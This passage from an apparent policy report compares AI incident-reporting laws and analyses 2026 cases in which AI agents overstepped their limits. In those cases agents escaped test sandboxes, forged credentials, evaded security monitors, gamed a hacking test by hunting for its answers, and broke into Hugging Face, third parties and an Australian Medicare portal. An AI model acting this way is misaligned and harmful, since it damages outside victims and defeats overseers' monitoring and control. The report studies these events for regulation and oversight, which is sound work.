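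The 2026 amendments did not formally postpone any of this. The amending regulation, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set most of the requirements for them. Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so its start date of 2 August 2026 has not changed.

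In practice, though, the article seems to bind almost nobody yet. Amended Article 111(2) applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. That includes every high-risk system now on sale in the EU. Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is also postponed. A regulator might argue that the descriptions in Annex III are clear enough to identify a high-risk system without Article 6, but it would still have to overcome the limit in Article 111(2).

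This gap could last well beyond 2027. A company could launch a recruitment tool in November 2027, never change its design significantly, and never have to file an Article 73 report. Only providers of systems intended for public authorities face a fixed deadline, 2 August 2030, that applies even if the design stays the same. Most software changes, so the size of the gap will depend on whether regulators treat retraining a model, or replacing it with a newer one, as a significant design change.

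The amendments also changed who receives incident reports for some systems. The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the right to receive serious incident reports from the providers of these systems among the Office's new powers. The Office must pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based.

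A provider's representative may not be in the country where the harm occurred. Suppose an American company has its representative in Ireland and its system injures someone in Poland. The new paragraph requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but doesn't mention the Polish one. The Office could still inform the Polish authority under its general duties to cooperate with national authorities, but under the ordinary Article 73 procedure the Polish authority would have received the report first.

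Some EU member states may not yet have an authority to receive reports. They had until 2 August 2025 to designate one, but the Future of Privacy Forum found in July 2026 that several had still not appointed all their authorities, and that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had notified a final single point of contact.

The Commission's guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September 2025. The Commission says the draft clarifies definitions, gives practical examples and explains how the article fits with other reporting laws. Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from August 2026. According to Future of Privacy Forum, the final version had still not appeared in July 2026, and none seems to have been published since. The Commission did publish a separate reporting template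 for general-purpose models with systemic risk on 4 November 2025.

Latham & Watkins put the maximum fine for reporting failures at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The list of finable breaches in Article 99(4) doesn't mention Article 73 by name, but a provider could still face that fine indirectly, because the listed duties include having procedures for reporting serious incidents. For systems under the AI Office, the amendments close this gap by extending the fines to any applicable provision of the Act.

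### China's cybersecurity deadlines

China has the shortest deadlines. The measures that grade cybersecurity incidents, in full the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in mainland China or provides services over one, which includes a company offering a chatbot. If an incident is relatively major or worse, the deadline depends on who runs the system:

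- Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and payment systems, have one hour to report to the department that supervises their sector and to the police. For the two highest levels of incident, that department then has half an hour to inform the Cyberspace Administration and the national police ministry.
- Central party and government departments, and the bodies directly under them, have two hours to report to their own department's internet affairs office. That office has one hour to pass on incidents of the two highest levels.
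- All other operators have four hours to report to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration, which also has one hour to pass on the most serious incidents.

An ordinary AI company therefore has four hours to report an incident, but a bank that runs the company's model inside a payment system may have only one. The measures also require operators to include a clause in their contracts obliging suppliers of security and maintenance services to promptly report any incidents they find. A supplier may then face a contractual deadline shorter than the legal one.

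Because nobody can explain a complicated failure in four hours, the measures let the operator first report which system failed, when, how badly and how the operator has responded so far, and send its analysis of the cause later. Within 30 days of finishing its response, the operator must submit a full review covering the cause, the harm, who was responsible, the corrections and the lessons. California requires nothing comparable, so on paper the Chinese authorities should get the more useful account of what went wrong.

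Penalties come from the Cybersecurity Law and related statutes. An amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for operators whose security failings have especially serious consequences. Operators that report late, omit or falsify information, or conceal an incident face heavier punishment if major harm results. An operator that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan and reported as required may receive a lighter penalty or none. This resembles the safe harbour that GovAI suggested for frontier developers, although officials decide afterwards whether the operator qualifies.

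### China's content rules and planned AI law

China also requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content and illegal use of their services. Under Article 14 of the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop the model from generating it, stop its spread, remove it, correct the problem by methods such as further training, and report to the relevant authority. A provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must keep records, report the activity, and act against the user, for example by restricting or suspending the service. The article requires prompt action but sets no deadline in hours. Depending on the breach, penalties are set by other laws or consist of warnings, orders to correct the problem and suspension of the service.

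Illegal content in China includes political material that is lawful in most democracies, so a foreign regulator would not regard every Article 14 report as evidence of a failure. Some of the reports could still be useful abroad, because a jailbreak that gets a model to write banned political slogans may also be used elsewhere to get instructions for making a weapon.

China also has guidance that deals with AI more directly. In 2025, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued a practice guide on emergency response for generative AI services, which covers how to classify, grade and handle security incidents. The national AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version appeared in September 2025, recommends tracking and sharing information about AI risks. Neither document is binding, and a general AI law is still only planned, so a company's legal duties come mainly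 from cybersecurity and content law.

This leaves out failures that neither damage a network or its data nor produce illegal content. A lending model might wrongly refuse thousands of applicants, or a diagnostic tool might miss tumours, without triggering either duty, although financial or medical regulators may have their own rules. The generative AI measures also exclude systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

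### Published counts of reports

None of the three jurisdictions appears to have published a total for the AI incident reports it has received, and California will be the first required to do so. California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* says the first annual report to the legislature on the incidents reviewed by the Office of Emergency Services is due on 1 January 2027. SB 53 requires that report to be anonymised and aggregated, so it may contain little more than numbers. Under the Chinese measures, reports go up through official channels, and no one is required to publish totals.

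For the EU, only scattered facts about individual cases are public. According to Hennis, the Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a German wiki, but not when the report arrived or which article it came under. OpenAI also told the AI Office that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). A Commission spokesperson told the news site Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on a third incident, which involved the software library RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

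In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The question suggests that, 15 months after the duty to file reports began, the AI Office did not trust the reports it had received to be complete, though the Commission may only have been checking what it already knew.

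### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who reports | Recipient | First deadline | Later stages | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Optional amended report | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | May depend on the office's rules | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, large developers only |
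| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | Under the Code, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (little practical effect before December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | 2, 10 or 15 days | Complete report, investigation and corrective action | €15 million or 3% of turnover; lower limits for smaller firms |
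| China, cybersecurity measures | Network operators | Sector department and police, a department's internet affairs office, or the provincial Cyberspace Administration | 1, 2 or 4 hours | Full review within 30 days of finishing the response | 10 million yuan |
| China, generative AI measures, Article 14 | Providers of public generative AI services | Relevant authority | Promptly; no fixed period | None specified | Depends on the law breached |

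### One fault on a Monday morning

Suppose that an invented company in San Francisco trains a frontier model and sells an AI agent built on it in all three markets. It released both in 2026 and has signed the EU Code. At 9:00 on Monday 11 January 2027, its engineers confirm that a faulty update made the agent ignore commands to stop. Over the weekend, agents posted the personal data of 1.2 million people in China and several thousand in the EU on a public website. They also cancelled drug orders at a French hospital, where a patient then died. If every period starts at 9:00, these filings may fall due, with times given for San Francisco:

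- **Monday, 13:00.** The Chinese subsidiary reports to its provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration, because the leak affects more than a million people. In China it is already 5:00 on Tuesday. China's personal information law also requires immediate notice of the leak, with no set number of hours.
- **Tuesday, 9:00.** If agents are still running and could kill or seriously injure someone, SB 53 requires a message to an appropriate authority, possibly in France. An early warning may also be due under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* dates the duty to report severe security incidents from 11 September 2026.
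- **Wednesday 13 January.** A report to the AI Office is due under the Code if the disruption at the hospital counts as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Thursday 14 January, 9:00.** The 72-hour periods end for New York's new office, for European data protection authorities and for the fuller Cyber Resilience Act report.
- **Saturday 16 January.** The Code's deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach expires.
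- **Thursday 21 January.** The Code's deadline for a death expires.
- **Tuesday 26 January.** California's 15-day report is due. SB 53 doesn't limit its loss-of-control trigger to deaths in California, so a death in France can count.

The company would update the AI Office every four weeks, and its full Chinese review would be due 30 days after it finished its response. If any Americans' data leaked too, state data breach laws could require more filings. Article 73 requires no report, because the agent was on the market before the high-risk rules applied.

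The company could send the AI Office one report by the earliest relevant date and add to it later, instead of filing separately for the breach and the death. The four-hour Chinese deadline is harder to manage because a subsidiary may learn of the fault hours after the engineers in California do, and it could be unclear whether the four hours began when the engineers found out or when the subsidiary did. A prudent company would alert someone in China before discussing the fault at length, even if it is night there.

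The company would have fewer reports to file if it had built its agent on another firm's model. It would still have to file the Chinese report and perhaps the European data protection and product security reports. The duties under SB 53, the RAISE Act and Article 55 would fall to the model's developer, which might not learn of the patient's death until the company told it.

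## The 2026 agent breaches: who was told, when and under which rule

Between April and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into the systems of outside organisations. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act were already in force, but it is doubtful that either law covered most of these events, so the companies largely decided for themselves whom to tell and when.

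### Hugging Face, July

OpenAI was running a test that measures how well models can hack. The agents should have had no internet access, but they exploited unknown flaws in the software that sealed them in, got out, and went looking for the test's answers on Hugging Face. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives most of the dates:

- **Late May.** An OpenAI team sees an agent leaving messages for other agents, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
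- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the hacking test and decide that the test can continue.
- **5 July.** After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal software service. OpenAI rebuilds it, and testing resumes on 7 July.
- **8 July.** Agents reach the internet again.
- **11–13 July.** Agents break into Hugging Face, run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories.
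- **16 July.** Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent system.
- **17 July.** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July.** Another alert at OpenAI starts an investigation.
- **20 July.** OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and gets in touch again. The two companies work out that they are investigating the same event.
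- **21 July.** OpenAI tells the public.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights the exchange of 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that its own agents were the attackers.

Hugging Face wrote in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it. Bailey (2026) reports in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that many experts assumed a foreign government was probing American defences. For five days, an accident at one American company could be mistaken for a hostile act by another state. Notifying governments quickly can help prevent that mistake, a benefit that has little to do with fixing the software.

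OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, but that was about eight weeks after the first warning. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity, and it did not mention the earlier alerts. The August report acknowledges that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that the leaders who handled the 5 July outage did not know about the agents' message board, although another team had seen an agent using it in May.

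When a reporting deadline runs from discovery, as California's does, it matters what counts as discovery. OpenAI could say that it discovered the breach on 20 July, even though some of its staff had known for weeks that agents were getting out. That claim would be harder to defend under New York's "reasonable belief" test.

### The Medicare portal, June

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then found a way into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not notice.

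In November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, adds some of the later dates. Times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time, so the breach is dated 19 June here and 18 June in many other accounts.

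| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
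| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security officials have now heard | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details for the first time | 95 |

The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. It then knew for 29 days without telling Australia. The government took the remaining nine days to pass the news to the Prime Minister's office. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the 29-day period, because a company has to know about a breach before it can report it.

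OpenAI says it took 29 days because it wanted to complete its investigation and give agencies a detailed account. It has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The EU Code and China's cybersecurity measures both address this problem by allowing an incomplete first report, and the email OpenAI eventually sent would have served as one. The five-paragraph email described the flaw, reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, and offered a briefing.

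The government's delay was partly due to where OpenAI sent the email. The inbox was for tips about security flaws, and the message described a "security vulnerability", so it probably looked routine. But the choice of inbox explains only the first day and a half. A weekend then passed, validation took until Tuesday, and it took another four days for news of the confirmed flaw to reach the Prime Minister's office. A company that had written on 13 August would have faced the same slow process.

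OpenAI first described access to four Australian government systems and later gave notice of a sixth site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). At the hearing on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised for the access and for how the company had handled it.

### Three organisations and Anthropic, from April

OpenAI's statement about a breach prompted Anthropic to look for its own. On Thursday 23 July, two days after the statement, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching their records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. By Friday, staff had identified six runs, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model got into the real systems of three organisations.

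In these cases, the models did not have to escape the test environment to reach real systems, because it was connected to the internet. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the environment, had misunderstood each other about whether it was connected. The models were told they had no internet access, and most of the time they treated real systems as part of the exercise. The most serious intrusion exposed credentials and several hundred rows of a company's live data.

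On Monday 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and reached two of the three victims, neither of which had detected anything. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July. The two victims heard within three days of Anthropic finding the breach, a tenth of the time that OpenAI took with Australia, although the intrusions could be more than three months old. The account mentions no contact with a regulator or a government. It doesn't name the victims or their countries, so an authority abroad could not tell whether it had a case to look into.

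### Whether SB 53 required a report

| Event | SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Arguable, under the deception trigger | Arguable for the commercial model, probably not for the internal one |
| Medicare portal | Probably not | Probably not, because the model was experimental |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Probably not | Depends on when each model went on the market |

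New York's act does not take effect until 2027, and China's cybersecurity measures cover networks in mainland China, where nobody has reported a victim.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach: nobody died or was injured, and the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The first reason rules out the triggers for stolen weights and loss of control. The second overstates the exclusion, which applies only to the deception trigger and covers only tests meant to provoke that deception. OpenAI's test measured hacking, so the exclusion would probably not apply if the agents also deceived OpenAI to defeat its monitoring.

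At OpenAI's request, the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed the Hugging Face breach. They found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding humans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The agents also forged administrator credentials inside OpenAI. A court could treat this as deceiving the developer, or as ordinary hacking that happened to take place on the developer's network.

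The harder condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" for itself and for the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a state attorney would quote that. OpenAI could answer that the agents were seeking test answers and did limited damage. Bailey concludes that no frontier AI law in California, Illinois or New York would have required a report. That may well be right for California, but if so, it is because the bar for catastrophic risk is high, not because testing is exempt.

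Even if the duty applied, it would not have led to earlier disclosure. Fifteen days from 20 July is 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI made the incident public. California would have gained an official record of the incident and could have counted it in its annual report.

The other two events are easier to classify. Anthropic's models mostly treated their environment as a simulation, and nothing in the company's account suggests that they deceived Anthropic. The agent in the Medicare portal exploited a flaw in a third party's server, and the public record contains no sign that it misled OpenAI.

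### The EU's research exemption

The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, which an accidental escape does not closely resemble. OpenAI describes the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. On the ordinary reading, Article 55 does not entitle the AI Office to a report about it.

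But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and it is a commercial product, although the copies in the test had fewer safeguards than the ones customers use. According to OpenAI's technical report, one GPT-5.6 agent ran code on a Hugging Face production server, and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one. The exemption covers testing before a model's release, so it protects a company much less when it tests a product it already sells. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code in 2025, and its five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from 20 July, fell on 25 July.

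OpenAI could therefore arguably have met its duty by reporting only what the GPT-5.6 agents did and leaving out the internal model's part, which was most of the attack. The company did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but the date and contents of that report are not public.

Anthropic's three incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic has not published the date of each incident, so outsiders can't tell whether Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 was already on sale when its incident happened. If either was, and if the breach counted as serious, the five-day reporting deadline, counted from 24 July, fell on 29 July, the day before Anthropic published its account.

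The Commission seems to be considering a different route. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers have disputed that the Act covers internal research. Their case looks strong for models that nobody outside the company could use, but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. The companies can also argue that the breaches all took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its power to fine.

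### Whether anyone had to tell Australia

None of the American, European or Chinese rules required OpenAI to notify the Australian government. SB 53's 24-hour message, which is for cases of imminent danger, could in principle go abroad, but nothing suggests that the Medicare breach put anyone in such danger. Rules on data breaches usually require the breached organisation to report, but in this case that organisation did not know about the breach. Australia had no general duty for AI developers to report incidents.

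OpenAI's timing can still be compared with the deadlines in other rules. This comparison assumes that some duty covered the Medicare breach, although legally none probably did, and that the period began on 12 August, by which time OpenAI had certainly recorded the breach.

| Rule borrowed for comparison | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach, 5 days | 17 August |
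| California, 15 days | 27 August |
| Actual email, after 29 days | 10 September |

The email would have missed every one of these deadlines, the longest by two weeks. It may have been later still, since 12 August is the latest possible date of discovery. But the comparison is somewhat harsh on OpenAI, which was searching through what it describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A company doing that may have many possible incidents it has not yet sorted. A short deadline would have forced OpenAI to warn Australia before it knew how bad the breach was, though Australia arguably needed that early warning.

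### What governments did next

American states used their general legal powers. Fifteen told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and in late August Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the subpoena as part of an investigation into the incident. A subpoena can obtain emails and logs that an SB 53 report doesn't have to include, but investigators may not share that material unless the case goes to court.

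In October the European Commission's AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information. It had judged the documents they provided voluntarily to be insufficient, according to Euronews as relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the subjects included security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The proceedings may settle how far the research exemption goes, which would matter more to other developers than any fines.

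Australia went furthest towards a new rule. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese commissioned a rapid review in September, and on 10 November the government released its 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes three in detail:

- Recommendation 3 is to consider mandatory AI safety reporting with time limits, covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents that agents cause, among other things.
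- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways of supporting timely reports of incidents and near misses. One is to protect developers that disclose, along the lines of Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that companies volunteer about cyber incidents.
- Recommendation 8 is to consider changes to criminal law, including an offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

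The accepted wording is "consider" and "explore", so the government has not yet committed to a particular duty. Albanese also promised a new regulator with significant penalties, and the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. The obligations under consideration include rapid notice to the Australian government, which would have filled the gap left by the other rules if it had been required in August. When a reporter asked whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws, Albanese did not answer directly.

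Recommendations 4 and 8 could conflict unless the protection for disclosures covers the new criminal charge. The government has published neither the review's findings nor its reasoning, so it is hard to tell how it intends to combine the two recommendations.

### What other developers could learn

The published accounts are unusually detailed for any industry, and they came out within weeks. In July, AI executives demanded details that OpenAI had not released (Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026)), and Bailey listed questions about when the company knew, who detected the breach and whether the agents had attacked anyone else. OpenAI answered most of these questions in its 37-page report of 26 August, which no statute required it to publish.

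Some of OpenAI's findings are useful to anyone who tests agents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the hacking test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Developers elsewhere can check their own tests for tasks that may have no solution. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when the proper tools failed. It reported the flaws in the third-party software to the vendor, so the vendor's other customers can benefit from a fix without knowing anything about AI.

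OpenAI writes that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But before making this claim, the company had improved its monitors at catching the same behaviour that the incident involved. A developer that installs similar monitoring should not expect the same success against a kind of failure that nobody has described yet.

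Other companies could learn from Anthropic to check for themselves that a test environment has no internet connection, even when a supplier runs it, and to tell the model which systems are in scope. Anthropic urged other laboratories to review their records as it had done. Meta later disclosed that one of its models had also hacked real systems during testing.

The order of disclosure affected what people looked for. Both July accounts concerned hacking tests, and Anthropic's first review covered only its cybersecurity evaluations. The agent in the Medicare portal was doing desk research on health spending, so a company that searched only its hacking tests in August would have missed a similar case. OpenAI did not tell even the victim until 10 September. By the October hearing, Anthropic had checked its transcripts for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and reported finding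 none.

The companies still hold much of the information about the breaches. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. Their 91-page analysis therefore provides no independent check on the missed warnings in May and June, the response to the outage on 5 July, or the Medicare breach. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others to protect the victims. Only OpenAI and Anthropic know how thorough their searches were, and neither has published an estimate of how many intrusions such a search would miss.

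When KQED published its article in July, Google DeepMind, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had disclosed no similar events. Outsiders cannot tell whether these companies have searched their records for any. Their agents may have stayed inside their test environments, or the companies may not have searched, or they may have searched and not disclosed what they found.

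## Finding the cause and protecting the reporter: what aviation does

OpenAI decided which week of its agents' activity the outside reviewers would examine. After an air crash, neither the airline nor the manufacturer can make such a decision, because the Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty, makes a government responsible for the investigation. The treaty's Annex 13 sets the rules for investigating accidents, which ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, maintains for its 193 member states.

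### How several countries investigate one crash

Annex 13 gives a role to five states: the State of Occurrence, where the accident happened, and the states where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and manufactured. One country often has several of these roles. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a guide from the international federation of pilots' associations, sets out the procedure:

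1. The State of Occurrence protects the evidence and promptly notifies the other four states. It also notifies ICAO if the aircraft is a jet or weighs more than 2,250 kg.
2. The other states send what they know about the aircraft and crew. Each may appoint an accredited representative to take part in the investigation, with advisers, who often come from the manufacturer or the airline.
3. The State of Occurrence investigates through an authority independent of its aviation regulator, or delegates the work to another state. If it does neither, any of the other four can ask to take over, and should go ahead if it hears nothing for 30 days.
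4. If the accident draws heightened public attention, the investigators should publish a preliminary report of the established facts within 30 days.
5. The investigators send a draft of the final report to the participating states, which have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. Comments that the investigators reject should appear in an appendix.
6. The final report should come out within 12 months if possible. If it is late, the investigating state must publish a statement on each anniversary describing its progress and any safety issues.

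A crash in international waters has no State of Occurrence, so the state of registry leads, as Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) explains.

The investigation's only purpose is to prevent accidents. Stovold, Wilson and Bond (2026), in *Silence as Risk*, quote the clause that separates it from court proceedings: "It is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." A mechanic who expects a prosecutor to read the interview will probably say less. Blame can also end an inquiry too early, because a court that has found that a pilot pulled the wrong lever doesn't need to ask why two levers looked alike. Police and courts can still run their own cases, but Annex 13 restricts their use of witness statements and cockpit voice recordings.

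IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that only 63% of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 met the treaty's requirements. The rate ranged from 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, to 19% in Africa. Stovold and colleagues cite an overlapping IATA dataset of 269 accidents between 2018 and 2023, of which 57% led to a published final report. They identify criminal proceedings as the most common source of delay and also list national security, a shortage of experts and cases in which the state itself may be at fault.

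In March 2026 ICAO's council adopted an amendment in response. According to ICAO, it gives guidance on managing conflicts of interest, for example by transferring the investigation to another state or inviting outside observers, and clarifies that investigators must have unrestricted access to evidence without delay. The changes apply from 23 November 2028 and carry no sanctions.

### Confidential reports of near misses

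On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached pilots at TWA.

The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and anyone else involved in flying.

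Reporters put their name and contact details on a separate strip of the form, so NASA's analysts can telephone them with questions. The analysts then date-stamp the strip and send it back without keeping a copy. They remove names and other identifying details from the report before adding it to a public database. After that, NASA can't tell who filed it. The exceptions are reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on with the name attached.

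The reporter also gets limited protection from penalties. The FAA may not use the report itself as a basis for punishment. If it learns of the violation in some other way, it can still put the violation on record, but it waives the fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person lacks the competence to hold a licence
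- the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the past five years
- the person filed the report within ten days

The system takes in roughly 100,000 reports in a typical year and has received about two million since it began. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes run by the FAA itself, each for a different group of aviation workers. Overlap in reporting is useful. They cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the FAA's reports and added information to another 7% that had come from elsewhere.

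The European Union has both compulsory and voluntary reporting. Under Regulation 376/2014, pilots, engineers, controllers and other listed staff must report certain events that could endanger an aircraft within 72 hours, normally to their employer. The employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. National databases leave out names. Employers may not punish staff over what they report, and states may not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they know about only from a report. These protections don't cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies.

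Each member state sends its records to the European Central Repository, which regulators and accident investigators throughout the EU can search. Airlines and manufacturers can request information relevant to their own work, and those based outside the EU apply to the European Commission. An engineer in Brazil can therefore learn about a near miss in Portugal, but has to know to request the information.

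### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s. On each, a false reading from one sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The same Lion Air aircraft had a near miss the evening before the first crash. It behaved in the same way with a different crew, who switched off the motor that was moving the tail surface and landed safely. In the aircraft's log, they recorded some faulty readings but not the continuous stall warning or the switches they had used. Indonesia's investigators later listed this omission among the factors that contributed to the crash.

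The investigators kept to the Annex 13 timetable. Their preliminary report, published in late November 2018, showed that the aircraft's two sensors had disagreed by about 20 degrees and that the nose had repeatedly gone down automatically while the pilots tried to raise it. The final report came out on 25 October 2019, just under twelve months after the first crash but more than seven months after the second.

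In early December 2018 FAA staff had estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its roughly 45-year lifetime, or one every three years. Before that estimate, the FAA had ordered airlines to add instructions to their flight manuals. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, assuming that pilots who followed the instructions would cope. The public learned of the estimate at a congressional hearing in December 2019.

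China was the first to ground the MAX, on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. That same day, the FAA told other regulators that it still considered the aircraft airworthy. The EU's regulator grounded it on 12 March. The United States, which had designed the aircraft and knew most about it, was the last of the three to ground it, on 13 March, after satellite data and wreckage had linked the two crashes.

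Annex 13 worked as intended in the Lion Air case, but the regulator in the state of design misjudged how urgently to act on the findings, a decision it made largely alone. Foreign regulators had the preliminary report but had not seen the estimate of 15 crashes, and some might have acted in December if they had. This suggests that governments need to share estimates of how likely an AI failure is to recur, as well as accounts of what went wrong.

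The second investigation went less smoothly. Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, three years and nine months after the crash. America's accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), then published its comments separately, complaining that Ethiopia had left them out of the report.

### China Eastern flight 5735

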